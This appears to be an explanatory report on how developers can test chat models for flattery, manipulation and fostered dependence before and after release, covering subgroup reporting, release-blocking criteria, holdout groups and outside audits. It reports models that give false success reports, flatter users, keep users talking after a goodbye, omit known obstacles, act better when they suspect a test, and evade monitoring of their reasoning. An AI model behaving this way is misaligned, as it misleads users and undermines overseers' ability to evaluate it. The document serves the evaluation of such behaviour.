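Testers can't be sure which clue a model has learned to use. In one follow-up experiment, the model learned to respond to the user's favourite colour, so a test that varied only gullibility could have missed its behaviour. It makes sense to vary many traits, including age, loneliness and how often the user has agreed with the assistant before. Testing 20 traits at the usual 5 per cent significance level gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so testers should check any worrying result on new conversations.

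Testing with training conversations matters because a model may misbehave only in conversations like those where it earned approval. The match needn't be exact, because harmful behaviour in the experiments consistently spread to other topics within the same setting. A model that had learned to encourage one bad habit was likely to encourage others. But quiz questions and essay feedback were too different from the training conversations to reveal the behaviour.

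Developers should then report the results for each group of users separately. An update could lower the rate of harmful replies from 1 to 0.8 per cent for 98 per cent of users and raise it from 1 to 10 per cent for the other 2 per cent. The overall rate would fall from 1 to 0.98 per cent, and a team that saw only this figure would count the update as an improvement.

Reporting results by group for real users requires the company to work out who is lonely or easily led, and someone could use a list of those people to exploit them. The company can reduce this risk by having a program label users temporarily, add up the results for each group, and delete the labels before anyone uses the data for training or advertising.

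### When to block a release

A developer needs to decide what would stop a release before it sees the A/B results, because a large rise in daily users makes it tempting to explain away a bad test. The following findings would be good reasons to block one:

| What testers find | When it blocks the release |
|---|---|
| False reports of success, such as confirming a failed booking | More common than in the current model, in any group of users |
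| Worse advice for users who seem vulnerable | The gap appears again on new conversations |
| Replies that keep people talking after a goodbye | More frequent than a fixed limit |
| Kinder verdicts on a plan when the user claims it | The difference exceeds a fixed limit |
| Objections from experienced testers | Nobody has measured the problem they describe |

The last row covers problems that have no test yet. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt that the new model was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. An objection should lead to a measurement, though it needn't stop a release for good. For example, testers who find a new model's praise excessive could have it judge 200 weak business plans and compare its verdicts with the current model's, which might take a day.

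The person who decides shouldn't also be responsible for growth. Anyone with a target for daily users, like the one OpenAI set in October 2025, has a reason to find the objections unconvincing. A safety lead with no usage target could hold the veto. The chief executive could overrule the veto, but would have to give the board written reasons.

Such a rule will sometimes delay a model that would have helped people. People might keep talking after a goodbye because they had another question, and a message count doesn't distinguish them from people who stayed out of guilt. The remedy is to read some of those conversations, as De Freitas and colleagues did in their study of farewells, before deciding whether to delay the model.

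Some effects appear only after release, so the company should keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old model for comparison. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's early enthusiasm for warm models faded while their sadness at parting from them grew. The comparison should therefore last at least four weeks, and three months would give dependence more time to show. An urgent safety fix would have to go to both groups, and the company should end the comparison early if one group is clearly doing worse.

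A large enough comparison group can also show whether rare crises have become more common. A test with 100,000 people per version was too small to detect a rise in signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07 to 0.084 per cent of users. About 620,000 per version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. One per cent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is 12 million people, enough to detect a relative rise of about 3 per cent, provided the program that looks for the signs makes the same errors with both models. Few other companies have enough users to do this.

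### OpenAI's commitments and what followed

OpenAI's commitments of May 2025 cover part of this testing. Before then, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to explicitly approve each model's behaviour. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to explain known limitations even for small updates.

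The commitments don't specify thresholds, who makes the decision, or how long to follow users after release. Early volunteers may help find odd behaviour, but people who sign up to test software are probably better at spotting flattery than the average user, and less likely to depend on it.

The release of GPT-6.2 gives some idea of how OpenAI applies its tests. After finding that the models had become easier to trick into breaking the rules, OpenAI changed which high-risk requests they refuse. It also found that the models omitted known obstacles more often. It disclosed this, as its promise about limitations required, but released the models anyway. That may have been reasonable if the omissions were minor and the models were better in other ways. Because OpenAI published no threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it weighed the finding against a standard or simply accepted it.

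### What outsiders would need to see

Independent groups can test a finished product without the company's help. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk. Such tests cover the released product's settings and standing instructions, which tests of the model alone can miss. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did better with the safety instructions it has on claude.ai than without them.

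But these testers can't see what the company rewarded. When they find that an assistant flatters people, they can't tell whether the cause was a reward for thumbs-ups, a choice among finished models or the preferences of paid raters, and each has a different remedy. They also lack the conversations used in training, which Williams and colleagues consider necessary for finding the behaviour.

An auditor with proper access would start with a list of every reward and its weight, and the metrics the company uses to choose between models, since selection alone can make a model more flattering. The auditor would then check past A/B tests for how often the more manipulative version won and whether the company released it. These checks would also provide the kind of records that are missing for websites.

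Usage data would let the auditor compare groups of users over months. The company could keep the conversations on its own computers and let the auditor run tests there and take away only totals. It can reasonably keep the exact reward weights secret from competitors, but publishing whether the reward includes time spent or return visits would reveal little of commercial value.

Outside organisations already do some testing before release. The GPT-6 Astra system card contains alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It could also cover flattery and encouraging dependence, but testers would have to look for them specifically.

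### Models that suspect a test

In any test before release, a model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without putting this into words.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. Flattery learned from ratings may be more like a habit, which would appear in tests too. But if a model does become more careful when it suspects a test, it will give good advice to both copies of an invented user, and the difference in how it treats them will disappear.

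Checking a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion helps only while the reasoning is informative. Mowshowitz notes that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

Testers can also make the conversations harder to distinguish from real ones. ImpactBench's simulated users make typing errors, and experts rated 81 per cent of the sampled conversations as realistic. Developers can go further by replaying real conversations, with users' consent, up to the moment someone says goodbye and having the new model write the next reply. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI used a similar method for coding, simulating deployment on internal traffic from its coding tool, Codex, to forecast misbehaviour. A replay can test only one reply at a time, though, because the user's next message was a response to the old model.

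After release, a developer can check whether its tests were accurate. Users' goodbyes are useful for this because they are common. If the model responded manipulatively to 10 of 1,000 goodbyes in testing but to 60 of 1,000 from real users, the developer would know that its tests had understated the problem, whether or not the model had recognised that it was being tested.
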